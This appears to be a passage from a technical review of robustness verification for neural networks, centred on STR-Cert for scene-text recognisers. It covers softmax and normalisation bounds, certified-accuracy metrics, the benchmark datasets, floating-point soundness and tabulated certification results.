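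**DeepT**, a verifier that Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, describes the possible values with zonotopes, as Cert-RNN does for LSTMs. According to Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, it starts from an equivalent formula for softmax:

p_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≥2} exp(x_j − x_1))

This form needs no final product and depends only on differences between scores, so a perturbation that raises all the scores by the same amount cancels out. However, DeepT must give the upper and lower lines for the exponential the same slope, while Shi and colleagues can use different slopes. Every relaxed step in a zonotope verifier adds noise variables. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) credits DeepT with better speed and precision through techniques that include reducing the number of these variables and requiring the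 softmax weights to add up to 1.

Wei and colleagues avoid drawing a straight line at every stage. Their upper bound uses the logarithm of the weight:

log p_1 = −log(1 + Σ_{j≥2} exp(x_j − x_1))

The sum inside the logarithm gives this method its name, log-sum-exp. Let a and b be the lowest and highest values that p_1 can take, given the ranges of the scores. Between log a and log b, the exponential function lies below the line that joins its two ends, so

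p_1 ≤ a + (b − a)(log p_1 − log a)/(log b − log a)

with log p_1 replaced by the formula above. For the lower bound, they keep the exponential in the numerator and replace those in the denominator with their upper lines E_j:

p_1 ≥ exp(x_1) / Σ_j E_j(x_j)

The upper bound is concave and the lower bound is convex, so any plane tangent to the upper bound lies above it everywhere, and any plane tangent to the lower bound lies below it. The verifier uses the tangent planes at the midpoint of the score ranges. It therefore replaces a curve with a plane only once, after assembling the whole formula.

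An example with two scores, each ranging from −1 to 1, shows the difference. The true weight of the first score ranges from 0.12 to 0.88 and equals 0.5 when both scores are 0. The table below gives the bounds at that point. The method in the first row combines the best features of the two older methods, as Wei and colleagues do for their comparison. The method in the second row uses the older decomposition, but with a single plane at the end.

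| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line at every stage | 0.206 | 0.912 | 0.706 |
| Exponential and reciprocal, one plane | 0.210 | 0.790 | 0.580 |
| Log-sum-exp, one plane | 0.324 | 0.665 | 0.341 |

The oldest upper bound is looser than the constant 0.88, which requires only the ranges of the scores. Wei and colleagues found the same in tests on random scores, where the oldest bound was sometimes more than ten times looser.

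### How many more proofs do better softmax bounds give?

Wei and colleagues tested the bounds on three MNIST classifiers with self-attention, using 500 images for each. The table gives the percentage of images certified at a budget of 5/256 (about 0.02). The last column gives results for a variant that measures all scores relative to the one with the highest midpoint before drawing the lines E_j. The variant helps when one weight is much larger than the rest.

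| Network (accuracy) | A line at every stage | Exponential and reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (89.2%) | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| Medium (98.2%) | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Large (99%) | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |

The choice of bounds mattered much less on a transformer that classifies film reviews. At the largest budget, the percentage certified rose from 26.4 with the old bounds to 28.2 with log-sum-exp. At the two smallest budgets, all the methods gave the same result.

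Shao and colleagues chose the log-sum-exp bounds for STR-Cert, citing a proof that they are tighter than the alternatives. They also considered fitting a plane to x/y from samples, as Prover does for LSTM products. The proof of tightness is narrower than they suggest. For the lower bound, it covers only two scores, while a ViTSTR softmax has 81. It also applies to the curved bounds, whereas STR-Cert uses the planes that touch them. In the table above, the plain log-sum-exp planes certified fewer images on the small network than the exponential-reciprocal ones. STR-Cert's appendix gives the plain formulas, so the relative variant might certify more text images with little extra computation.

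### Making the weights add up to 1

The formulas above bound each weight separately, so together they allow combinations that softmax can't produce, such as every weight reaching its upper limit at once. Shao and colleagues remove many of these combinations with a simple substitution.

Suppose softmax has N outputs p_i, each between l_i and u_i. The verifier picks one output k and replaces it with

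p_k = 1 − Σ_{i≠k} p_i

This is a linear function of the other outputs, so backsubstitution can use it without any loss. The limits of the other outputs now imply limits for p_k:

1 − Σ_{i≠k} u_i ≤ p_k ≤ 1 − Σ_{i≠k} l_i

The width of this new interval is the sum of the widths of all the other intervals. This sum is smallest when k is the output with the widest interval, so STR-Cert replaces that one.

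For example, three weights might have the intervals 0.4 to 0.95, 0.05 to 0.3, and 0.05 to 0.2. The first interval is the widest. Its new lower limit is 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5, and its new upper limit is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9. The width falls from 0.55 to 0.4.

The new interval can also be wider than the old one. If the three intervals were 0.2 to 0.5, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.4, the substitution would give the first weight a range from 0.1 to 0.7. With 81 weights of similar width, the new interval would be about 80 times as wide as the old one. Shao and colleagues describe dropping the old interval, but both intervals are valid, so a verifier could keep the tighter lower limit and the tighter upper limit.

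The equation is useful even when the interval gets wider. In the first example, suppose all three values v_j equal 1. Their weighted average is then 1, but the separate weight intervals only show that it lies between 0.5 and 1.45. With the substitution, the uncertain terms cancel and the verifier obtains exactly 1. When the values differ, uncertainty in the weights affects the result only through those differences. The weights in the image sampler also add up to 1 away from the border, so the same substitution could remove the excess that the sampler's bounds allow on a plain white image. Shao and colleagues do not report trying this.

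Shao and colleagues tested the refinement on its own in small synthetic networks, each with two hidden ReLU layers, a softmax, and a final layer that produced a single number. They varied the number of softmax inputs from 2 to 30. For each size, they certified 1,000 networks with random final-layer weights, on random inputs with a perturbation budget of 0.1, and compared the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the output. The refinement made the gap considerably smaller, even with 30 inputs, though that is still far fewer than ViTSTR's 81 positions. They show the gaps only in a plot, without exact figures. In the text recognisers, they never saw the refinement reduce the percentage certified.

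DeepT had already enforced this constraint in 2021, as Wei and colleagues point out. STR-Cert adds a way to express it in a DeepPoly-type verifier, where each neuron's linear bounds may refer only to earlier neurons.

### Softmax inside the attention decoder

The attention decoder uses softmax once per character, to weight the 7 columns of features. Let s be the decoder's previous output and h_t column t. The score of the column is

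e_t = a · tanh(Ws + Vh_t + b)

where a, b, W and V are learned. The verifier has to relax tanh, but the score contains no product of two uncertain numbers, because the decoder adds the contributions of s and h_t. Products appear only after softmax, when the decoder computes the weighted average Σ α_t·h_t. With 7 columns of 64 numbers each, that makes 448 products per character. The decoder's LSTM has 192 more.

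These numbers are small compared with those for a ViTSTR block, but the ranges are wider. The vector s comes from the decoder's LSTM, and its bounds loosen with every character. Wider ranges for s widen the ranges for the scores, and softmax bounds loosen quickly as those ranges grow. In the example with two scores, the log-sum-exp gap grows from 0.11 to 0.34 when the score range widens from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1, 1]. The loosely bounded attention weights then feed into the next LSTM step and loosen the bounds on s further.

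Both LSTM-based recognisers can also end with a softmax over the labels. The verifier can ignore this softmax because it does not change which label scores highest, so the sum-to-one refinement makes no difference to the CTC model.

### A normalisation layer without the division

Normalisation is exact in the table of steps only because Shao and colleagues simplify it. The standard layer normalisation in a transformer computes

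w·(x_i − μ)/σ + b

for each feature x_i of a position, where μ is the mean of the features, σ is their standard deviation, and w and b are learned. Unlike in batch normalisation, μ and σ depend on the current image, so they vary with the perturbation. The layer in STR-Cert's appendix subtracts μ but does not divide by σ. Since the mean is a linear function of the features, the bounds stay exact.

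Dividing by the standard deviation σ would add squares, a square root, a reciprocal and another product, and the verifier would have to relax each of these. The squares are the main difficulty because if a feature's difference from the mean can be either positive or negative, its square can be zero, which reduces the verifier's lower bound on σ.

Suppose a position has four features that lie 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 from their mean. Their standard deviation is 0.22, so the layer multiplies the distances by about 4.5. If the verifier bounds each distance only to within 0.2, the last two may be zero. The standard deviation can then be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.41, and the multiplier anywhere from 2.4 to 14. If the uncertainty is 0.3, all four distances may be zero, and only the small constant that the layer adds to the variance keeps the divisor positive. With a typical constant of 0.00001, the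 multiplier could reach 316.

Shi and colleagues made the same simplification in 2020 and measured its effect. The table shows results for one-layer networks, again as average L∞ budgets for a change to one word.

| Dataset | Normalisation | Accuracy | Certified budget | Nearest harmful word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | standard | 91.7% | 0.005 | 3.066 | 0.17% |
| Yelp | mean only | 91.5% | 0.043 | 0.155 | 27% |
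| SST | standard | 83.0% | 0.003 | 2.504 | 0.12% |
| SST | mean only | 83.2% | 0.036 | 0.111 | 32% |

The certified budgets alone understate how much the division weakened the certificates, because the nearest harmful word was also about 20 times further away in the standard networks. This suggests that those networks represent words on a larger scale. Relative to that distance, the division made the certificates more than 150 times weaker. With two layers, the certified L∞ budget of the standard networks rounded to zero.

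The five-block ViTSTR has ten normalisation layers, so these bounds would probably certify little if the layers were the standard version. Removing the division hardly changed accuracy in Shi and colleagues' tests, which makes it a reasonable choice for a new network. But a recogniser already trained with the division computes a different function, so bounds for the simplified layer would not be sound for it. Certifying an existing vision transformer requires either bounding the division or retraining the network without it.

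### Was STR-Cert the first to certify a vision transformer?

Shao and colleagues also write that, to the best of their knowledge, STR-Cert is the first method to certify the vision transformer, but this claim needs qualifying.

The earlier transformer verifiers do not clearly contradict it. *Are Transformers More Robust?* describes the experiments by Shi and colleagues and those for DeepT as sentiment classification, which involves no images. Wei and colleagues come closer to contradicting it. Their 2023 paper, published before Shao and colleagues submitted theirs, certified networks with self-attention on MNIST images against L∞ perturbations. Wei and colleagues do not call these networks vision transformers, but the hardest steps, softmax and the products around it, are the same, and STR-Cert takes its softmax bounds from their paper.

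Salman and colleagues had certified vision transformers with a different method in 2022, in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. They masked most of the image in many ways, used the transformer to classify each masked copy, and certified the majority vote. Their guarantee covers an attacker who can change everything inside a small patch, while STR-Cert's covers small changes to every pixel and applies to a single run of the network.

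STR-Cert's contribution was to carry linear bounds through the patches, positional encodings and blocks of a transformer that outputs a string. Earlier work had already given certificates for other vision transformers.

### Transformer verifiers since 2023

GenBaB, which Zhouxing Shi and others presented at a workshop in 2023, extends branch and bound from ReLU to general nonlinear functions. Splitting can help a great deal with softmax. In the example with two scores, the difference ranges from −2 to 2. If the verifier treats negative and positive differences as separate cases, the log-sum-exp gap at the middle of each case is about 0.09, compared with 0.34 without the split. But each head of a ViTSTR block has 81 × 81 = 6,561 weights, so a verifier could split only a few of them and would have to choose those that affect the margin most.

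Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, bound attention through its derivatives. For every output and every input of an attention layer, they compute a limit A on how fast the output can change with that input. If the inputs change by amounts δ, the output then changes by at most

Σ A·|δ|

This is easy to compute once the limits are known, but all the terms are positive, so none of them cancel. The table of limits is also large. For a layer with 81 positions and 128 features, like ViTSTR's, it would have 81² × 128², or about 107 million, entries.

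Bouri and colleagues use the limits mainly as a penalty during training, which makes the attention layers less sensitive. This let them work with much larger networks than the verifiers can handle, including BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, and ViT-Small, an image classifier. Their main results measure accuracy under particular attacks, so they do not show that networks of this size can be certified.

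Verifiers still directly handle only small networks. In 2020, Shi and colleagues certified transformers of up to three layers with 256 features and considered BERT too difficult to verify tightly. The deepest ViTSTR in the STR-Cert experiments has six blocks with 128 features. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still places linear upper and lower bounds on the query-key products and softmax, and describes transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

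## How is certified accuracy measured, and when can two figures be compared?

Two measures summarise a verifier's results on a set of test images. **Percentage certified** is the share of correctly read images for which the verifier found a certificate. **Certified accuracy** is the share of all test images that the network reads correctly and the verifier certifies. Shao and colleagues report the percentage certified. Work on training certifiable image classifiers mostly reports certified accuracy, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

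Clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed images that the network reads correctly, links the two:

certified accuracy = clean accuracy × percentage certified

A recogniser with 80% clean accuracy, and certificates for 60% of the images it reads correctly, has a certified accuracy of 48%. The table compares this recogniser, A, with an invented weaker one, B, on 1,000 images.

| Recogniser | Read correctly | Certified | Percentage certified | Certified accuracy |
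|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 480 | 60% | 48% |
| B | 500 | 400 | 80% | 40% |

B has a higher percentage certified because it misreads the blurred and slanted words, which are then excluded from the calculation. A may well certify every image that B certifies, plus 80 more, and still score lower.

Shao and colleagues list the percentage certified for each dataset but not the clean accuracy, so a reader cannot convert their figures exactly to certified accuracy. A rough conversion is possible for CUTE, their smallest dataset. Each network had to read at least 200 of CUTE's 288 test images correctly to fill the sample, so its clean accuracy was at least 69%. If the other correctly read images are like the sample, certified accuracy on CUTE is between 69% and 100% of the percentage certified.

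Both measures leave out certificates for wrong readings. A user who doesn't know the correct text can't leave them out, and some misreadings may be very stable. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a recogniser that reads the misspelt word "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES". Zhang found that decoders which feed labels back were more confident in their wrong readings of words with unusual letter combinations than they were on ordinary words.

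### What has to match

**Pixel scale.** Some software stores pixels as numbers from 0 to 1, and some from −1 to 1. The same budget allows half as much change on the second scale, because black and white are twice as far apart. Shao and colleagues do not state which scale they use. The table converts their budgets into the grey levels of an 8-bit image, which run from 0 to 255.

| Budget ε | Grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1 | Grey levels if pixels run from −1 to 1 |
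|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 0.005 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 1.28 |

Pixel values in an 8-bit strip can change only by whole levels, so at the two smallest budgets the original is the only 8-bit strip in the perturbation region, whichever scale applies. Certificates at these budgets still cover fractional changes, which can arise when software shrinks a larger photograph without rounding the result.

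**Image size and colour.** An attacker can change 2,000 numbers in a grey strip of 20 × 100 pixels and 6,000 in a colour strip of the same size, so the same ε describes a larger region for the colour strip. A certificate for the grey strip can also cover the photograph it came from if every pixel of the strip is an average of the photograph's pixel and colour values, because changing each value by at most ε then changes each pixel of the strip by at most ε. Some resizing methods, such as bicubic interpolation, give certain pixels negative weights and so can amplify the change.

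**Labels and scoring.** STR-Cert's 42 labels include the alphabet, digits and some punctuation, so there are too few to separate capital from small letters. A recogniser that distinguishes them has more competing labels to rule out at every frame. The usual score ignores case and removes everything except letters and digits before comparing two strings. *UnrealText* (2020), a paper on generating artificial training images, warns that this makes recognisers look better than they are. For certificates, it also matters whether these differences are removed before or after certification, because a change from "STOP" to "STOP." breaks a certificate for the exact string but does not affect the usual score. Two figures are also comparable only if they treat lexicons the same way.

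**Verifier and time limit.** A verifier that uses branch and bound can certify more images if it has a longer time limit or a faster computer. Shao and colleagues mention no time limit for STR-Cert, which does not use branch and bound. If a stronger verifier certified more images on another recogniser, the whole difference could be due to the verifier.

Comparing figures from separate papers can mislead even when the budget and dataset are the same. Melis and colleagues compared their training method, AD-CERT, with an earlier one, CC-DIST, on small colour photographs. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 0.5 percentage points higher than the published figure for CC-DIST. When they trained and verified both methods in the same software, the gap was 5.4 points. They attribute the difference between the two gaps mainly to the teacher network that both methods use, and concede that more tuning might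 have helped CC-DIST.

### What 200 images can show

Shao and colleagues certify the first 200 images in each dataset that a network reads correctly. A network that reads 95% of images correctly reaches 200 after about 211 images, while one that reads 70% correctly needs about 286. The two samples therefore only partly overlap, and the more accurate network's sample includes difficult images that the other network misread.

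The samples are also small. For a share p of n independent images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For one ViTSTR result, p = 57.5% and n = 200, so the margin is 6.9 points and the interval runs from about 51% to 64%. Two networks that score near this level on separate samples of this size must differ by almost 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An average over all six datasets uses 1,200 images and has a margin of less than 3 points.

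Testing both networks on the same images makes smaller differences detectable. Suppose that, of 200 images, the verifier certifies 14 only for the first network, 4 only for the second, and gives both the same result on the rest. The difference is 5 points with a margin of error of 4.1 points, just enough to tell the networks apart. The 200 images could be ones that both networks read correctly.

The formula assumes that the images are independent, but several words often come from one photograph. When Baek and colleagues looked for duplicates between two datasets, they found 34 photographs that contained 215 words. If a dataset lists its words photograph by photograph, the first 200 may come from only about 30 scenes, with shared lettering and lighting. The true margin would then be wider than the formula gives. On CUTE, the sample covers most of the dataset's 288 images, so sampling error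 is small if the question concerns only those images.

### The six test sets

The next table describes the datasets as researchers normally use them. The last two columns give the percentage of words read correctly by the best model that Baek and colleagues found in 2019 and by CLIP4STR-Huge, the most accurate recogniser overall in Zhang's tests. For IC13 and IC15, the percentages are for the smaller versions.

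| Dataset | Test images | Source | Best model, 2019 | CLIP4STR-Huge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K | 3,000 | Google image search, for example for billboards and house numbers | 87.9 | 99.4 |
| IC13 | 1,015 or 857 | photographs taken to capture the text | 93.6 | 99.1 |
| IC15 | 2,077 or 1,811 | head-worn camera, with the wearer moving | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| SVT | 647 | Google Street View | 87.5 | 99.1 |
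| SVTP | 645 | Street View, often seen at an angle | 79.2 | 97.7 |
| CUTE | 288 | natural scenes, often with curved text | 74.0 | 98.6 |

Baek and colleagues classify IIIT5K, IC13 and SVT as regular, meaning that the text is mostly horizontal and evenly spaced. They classify the other three as irregular. IC15 remains the hardest, and its images are often blurred, noisy or rotated.

CLIP4STR-Huge has a billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the CTC model in STR-Cert, but size accounts for only part of the progress. CRNN's accuracy on the smaller IC15 set rose from 69.4% in 2019 to 81.8% in Zhang's tests, although the model had just over 8 million parameters in both studies. Differences in training probably account for much of this gain.

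#### Which IC13?

Shao and colleagues describe their IC13 as the "born-digital" part of a 2013 competition, which contains text from images made on a computer, such as banners on web pages and in emails. It has 3,564 training and 1,439 test images. Baek and colleagues describe a different part of the competition, with 848 training and 1,095 test images of photographed text. Removing words with special characters leaves 1,015 test images, and also removing words shorter than three characters leaves 857.

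STR-Cert gives a name and two image counts for IC13 that fit the born-digital set. If that description is correct, its IC13 results don't measure robustness on photographs and are not comparable with other papers' IC13 results. But the description may be wrong, because Shao and colleagues also say that they follow the training setup of Baek and colleagues, which uses the photographs. They also mislabel IC15 as "focused" text, although its head-worn camera images belong to the competition's task on incidental text. The image counts they give for IC15 are the usual ones. The experiment's data files would show which IC13 set they used.

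Two versions of the same test set can give different scores. Baek and colleagues write that using different subsets of IC13 may shift performance by more than 15%. That figure appears to be an upper limit, since the smaller set omits 158 of the 1,015 images (15.6%). In their own tests of seven models, the smaller IC13 set raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 points, and the smaller IC15 set raised it by 5.2 to 5.8 points. The smaller IC13 set might instead lower the percentage certified, because it leaves out short words, which need fewer margins in an attention decoder or ViTSTR.

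#### Wrong labels and newer tests

Baek and colleagues checked every image in the benchmarks they used and found that 1.3% had a wrong label. The share rose to 6.1% when they counted errors in special characters and to 24.1% when they counted errors in letter case. A recogniser that reads a mislabelled image correctly is marked wrong, so a perfect recogniser with a perfect verifier could reach a certified accuracy of only about 99% under the usual scoring and 76% if case counted. *UnrealText* also reports incomplete labels in several benchmarks and provides new labels that record case and punctuation.

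Most scores on the six datasets are now above 95%, so these datasets no longer separate the best recognisers well. Union14M, which combines 14 sets of real images, has a benchmark with seven categories, including curved, artistic and multi-word text. Zhang instead regroups the existing test images by how rare each word and its rarest three-letter sequence are in a large training set. The nine specialised English recognisers tested were 10 to 18 points less accurate on words in the rarest fifth on both measures than on words in the middle fifth on both. CLIP4STR-Huge read 86.5% of the 474 rarest cases correctly, no better than a version one sixth its size. Grouping certificates in the same way would show whether they are mainly for common words.

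### The bracket between certificates and attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network reads correctly throughout the perturbation region. Certificates limit it from below and attacks from above:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network reads correctly and for which an attack finds no counterexample. It is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Better verifiers raise the lower bound, and better attacks reduce the upper one. Certified accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed accuracy under attack only if both are measured with the same network, images, perturbation budget and decoding rule.

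Melis and colleagues give a narrow and a wide example for image classifiers at a budget of 2/255. Both use the same network design, and the upper limit comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| Network | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with AD-CERT | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| Its teacher, trained only on adversarial examples | about 0% | 72.41% |

Robustness is undetermined for only 3.3% of images with the first network, but for nearly three quarters with the teacher. The teacher could therefore be more robust than the first network or much less robust.

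Its "about 0%" is also less certain than it looks. Melis and colleagues tried ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and certified none. A verifier that could certify 26% of all images would still certify none of ten random images about 5% of the time.

Shao and colleagues report no accuracy under attack, so their results give only the lower limit. They already ran attacks during training, so measuring the upper limit on the same 200 images would have added little work. For example, if STR-Cert certified 115 of these images and an attack changed the reading of 50 others, the share of robust images would lie between 57.5% and 75%, with 35 images undecided.

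### A certified limit on character errors

A long word with one uncertain letter lowers certified accuracy as much as one in which every letter is uncertain. Character error rate is more informative. It is the total edit distance between the readings and the correct texts, divided by the number of characters in the correct texts.

To certify a worst-case character error rate, a verifier needs an upper limit on the edit distance for each image. If the limits are 0 for "STOP", 1 for "fly" and 2 for "EXIT", no perturbation within the budget can push the character error rate on these three images above 3/11, or 27%. Certified accuracy is 33%, because only "STOP" has an exact certificate.

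Shao and colleagues do not compute such limits, but the sets M_t of possible labels at each frame provide most of the information needed to do so. How to compute a limit from them depends on the decoder.

- **ViTSTR.** If the end marker is certain to stay in its place, each uncertain frame before it can cause at most one substitution. The limit is therefore the number of uncertain frames.
- **CTC.** Changing the label at one frame can cause up to two edits. For instance, placing an a in the middle of three frames that all read l turns "l" into "lal". With k uncertain frames, the limit is 2k. Trying all the possible paths can give a lower limit. In the path -ff-l-yy--, where a blank may replace either f, the formula allows four edits, but the worst reading is "ly", which is one edit from "fly". The verifier would have to compute every set instead of stopping at the first one with more than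 three labels.
- **Attention.** After the first uncertain step, only the letters already certified are safe. If these are the first two letters of "STOP" and the decoder can output up to 20 characters, the limit is 18 edits. A separate certificate that the output never exceeds four characters would reduce it to two.

The measure can also include misread images. If a network reads "STOP" as "STEP" and the verifier proves that this reading is stable, the image adds exactly one edit. If the reading can change, the verifier adds the edit distance of the original mistake to the limit on further changes. Mistakes therefore can't improve a weak network's score, as they can with percentage certified.

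### Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

All the figures above assume that a certificate is valid for the recogniser in use. Verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to the claims of two verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that careful rounding inside the verifier, as in DeepPoly, does not solve the problem, because the bounds then contain the exact result but may not contain the result that a real computer produces.

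A computed sum can depend on the number format and the order of addition. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, which is also the result with 64-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so the result is 0. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in either format. The order used varies between graphics processors and software libraries, and it can change with the number of images processed together.

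Szász and colleagues built such sums into a handwritten-digit classifier as hidden switches. The network normally classified 98.11% of test images correctly, but accuracy fell to 0.11% when the precision or order of addition triggered the switch. In one version run on a graphics processor, this happened when the network received images one at a time but not in batches of ten.

They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on these networks. A verifier passed a test only if it certified none of the first 100 test images.

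| What flips the switch | Result |
|---|---|
| Number format (32-bit or 64-bit) | all failed |
| Many possible orders of addition | all passed |
| Fewer orders | DeepPoly and three others passed, four failed, including β-CROWN |
| Very few orders | all failed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the passes in the third row to luck, because nothing in these methods guarantees them. The failures in the last row are partly hypothetical, since none of the eight computing environments the team tested used an order that flips the switch. The failures in the first row can occur in practice, because changing the number format is enough to trigger the harmful behaviour.

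STR-Cert extends DeepPoly, so its certificates have the same limitation. The danger is greatest if an attacker supplied the network and knows where it will run. In an honestly trained recogniser, rounding matters mainly when a certified margin is very close to zero. The last layer of STR-Cert's CTC model adds 64 products to compute each logit. If every factor lies between −1 and 1, the 32-bit rounding error in this layer is at most about 64 × 64 × 2^−24, or 0.00024, whatever the order of addition. A verifier could require every margin to exceed the total error instead of zero, but it would also have to track the errors from all earlier layers, which may grow as they pass through the network.

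Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They expect one to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a known number format and a fixed order of operations. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as an option, since it can keep rounding errors within a known limit.

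## What did certification on six text datasets find?

At the smallest perturbation budget tested, 0.001, Shao and colleagues certified at least 88% of the correctly read images in every dataset for all three of their designs. At 0.005, the share ranged from 11% to 74.5%, depending on the design and dataset.

Shao and colleagues trained all three networks, the two LSTM-based ones with about 500,000 parameters and ViTSTR with about 700,000, on 14.4 million synthetic word images. Of these, 8.9 million came from MJSynth, a dataset of computer-drawn words blended with real photographs. The other 5.5 million were words cropped from SynthText, a dataset designed for training networks to find text in a scene. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 512 images each, or three to four passes through the data, and included adversarial training. Every 1,000 steps, they measured accuracy on real images from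 the training parts of four of the datasets. They kept the version with the highest accuracy, regardless of how easy it was to certify.

They then ran STR-Cert on the first 200 test images in each dataset that the network read correctly, so each image accounts for 0.5 percentage points of a result. The table gives the percentage certified, and its bottom row is the unweighted mean of the six figures above it.

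| Dataset | CTC, ε = 0.001 | CTC, 0.003 | CTC, 0.005 | Attention, 0.001 | Attention, 0.003 | Attention, 0.005 | ViTSTR, 0.001 | ViTSTR, 0.003 | ViTSTR, 0.005 | ViTSTR, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K | 98.5 | 76.5 | 48.5 | 91.0 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 24.0 |
| IC13 | 99.5 | 89.5 | 59.0 | 95.0 | 82.0 | 52.0 | 98.5 | 87.0 | 74.5 | 41.5 |
| IC15 | 95.5 | 56.5 | 18.0 | 89.5 | 35.0 | 11.0 | 95.5 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 11.5 |
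| SVT | 95.0 | 68.0 | 34.0 | 88.0 | 42.5 | 19.0 | 97.5 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 29.5 |
| SVTP | 94.5 | 62.5 | 36.5 | 88.5 | 58.0 | 21.5 | 96.0 | 61.5 | 43.0 | 21.5 |
| CUTE | 97.5 | 83.0 | 41.0 | 92.0 | 73.0 | 33.0 | 96.5 | 79.5 | 58.0 | 27.0 |
| Mean | 96.8 | 72.7 | 39.5 | 90.7 | 59.8 | 29.3 | 96.9 | 71.2 | 55.4 | 25.8 |

ViTSTR clearly leads the CTC model only at a perturbation budget of 0.005. The two are level at 0.001. At 0.003 the CTC model is 1.5 points ahead, but chance could produce a gap of about 4 points between two such averages. At 0.005, ViTSTR is ahead on all six datasets, by margins ranging from 6.5 points on SVTP to 24.5 on SVT. The table has no figures for the CTC and attention models at 0.01, so the evidence for ViTSTR's lead comes from a single budget.

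The attention model has a lower figure than either of the others on every dataset at each budget they share.

### Which images are hard to certify?

IC13 has the highest figure in all ten columns. IC15, whose blurred pictures come from a head-worn camera, has the lowest in eight columns and the third lowest in the other two. The order of the other four datasets does not simply follow how hard their words are to read. The best model of 2019 read the curved words of CUTE less accurately than those of IIIT5K, SVT or SVTP, yet CUTE has the second-highest figure at 0.003 for all three designs.

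Part of the reason may be that the percentage excludes every word the network misread, so the curved words that remain may be the clear ones. Contrast may also matter. With a budget of 0.005, an attacker can darken the background and lighten the ink, reducing the difference between them by up to 0.01. That is 2% of the difference if ink and background are 0.5 apart, but 20% if they are only 0.05 apart, as in a faint or blurred picture. Shao and colleagues did not test either explanation.

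Longer words are also harder to certify. For the CTC and attention models, the percentage certified falls steeply once the predicted text is longer than nine characters, and certifying the attention model with STR-Cert is difficult at eleven or more. ViTSTR's percentage falls less. Shao and colleagues show this in a plot without exact figures. They attribute the difference to the LSTM bounds, which lose precision at every step, whereas ViTSTR predicts all its labels in parallel.

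That can't be the whole explanation, because ViTSTR's percentage falls too. Certifying an eleven-letter word requires proving 12 labels, including the end marker, compared with 4 for "fly". Each letter is also only about 9 pixels wide, compared with 33 in "fly".

The CTC model may also be handicapped by having too few frames. It needs at least one per letter, and Shao and colleagues say only that the number of frames varies from 11 to 21 between models. The filter sizes they list for the CTC model shrink the 100-pixel strip to 9 columns, or to 11 if the last layer has padding, so this model is probably at the low end. With 11 frames, an eleven-letter word would fill every frame, and changing any label would change the text.

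#### Confidence

Shao and colleagues define the confidence of a reading as the product of the confidences of its predictions. When they kept only images above a confidence threshold, the percentage certified rose with the threshold, to nearly 100%. We would expect this from softmax. If the winning label has a probability of 0.99, no rival can have more than 0.01, so on the original image the winning logit leads by at least ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and the bounds can be quite loose before the proof fails. At a probability of 0.6, the guaranteed lead is only about 0.4.

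For thresholds of 0.1 and above, the CTC model has the highest certified percentage of the three. Shao and colleagues point to frames whose label can change without changing the text. These frames often have low confidence, which lowers the product even though the string may be stable.

But the same threshold may also be stricter for CTC. If the product runs over all frames, CTC needs an average probability of 0.81 per frame to reach 0.1 with 11 frames, and 0.90 with 21. ViTSTR needs an average of only 0.63 per label for "STOP", which has five labels including the end marker. The CTC readings that pass would then have higher confidence to begin with, so the comparison would be weak evidence about the designs.

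### Deeper networks

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with an extra convolutional layer in the CTC and attention models, and with four and six transformer blocks in ViTSTR. The means below are again calculated from their results for the six datasets.

| Network | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, 5 convolutional layers | 96.8 | 72.7 | 39.5 | – |
| CTC, 6 convolutional layers | 94.8 | 69.8 | 35.5 | – |
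| Attention, 5 convolutional layers | 90.7 | 59.8 | 29.3 | – |
| Attention, 6 convolutional layers | 87.7 | 55.1 | 25.5 | – |
| ViTSTR, 4 blocks | 97.1 | 72.2 | 56.2 | 26.9 |
| ViTSTR, 5 blocks | 96.9 | 71.2 | 55.4 | 25.8 |
| ViTSTR, 6 blocks | 92.5 | 61.1 | 43.3 | 18.1 |

They attribute the decline to approximation errors that build up with every layer, and say the attention model declines more with the extra convolutional layer because the error then passes through two LSTMs. On average, the attention model does decline more at 0.001 and 0.003, but at 0.005 it loses 3.8 points and the CTC model loses 4.0. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

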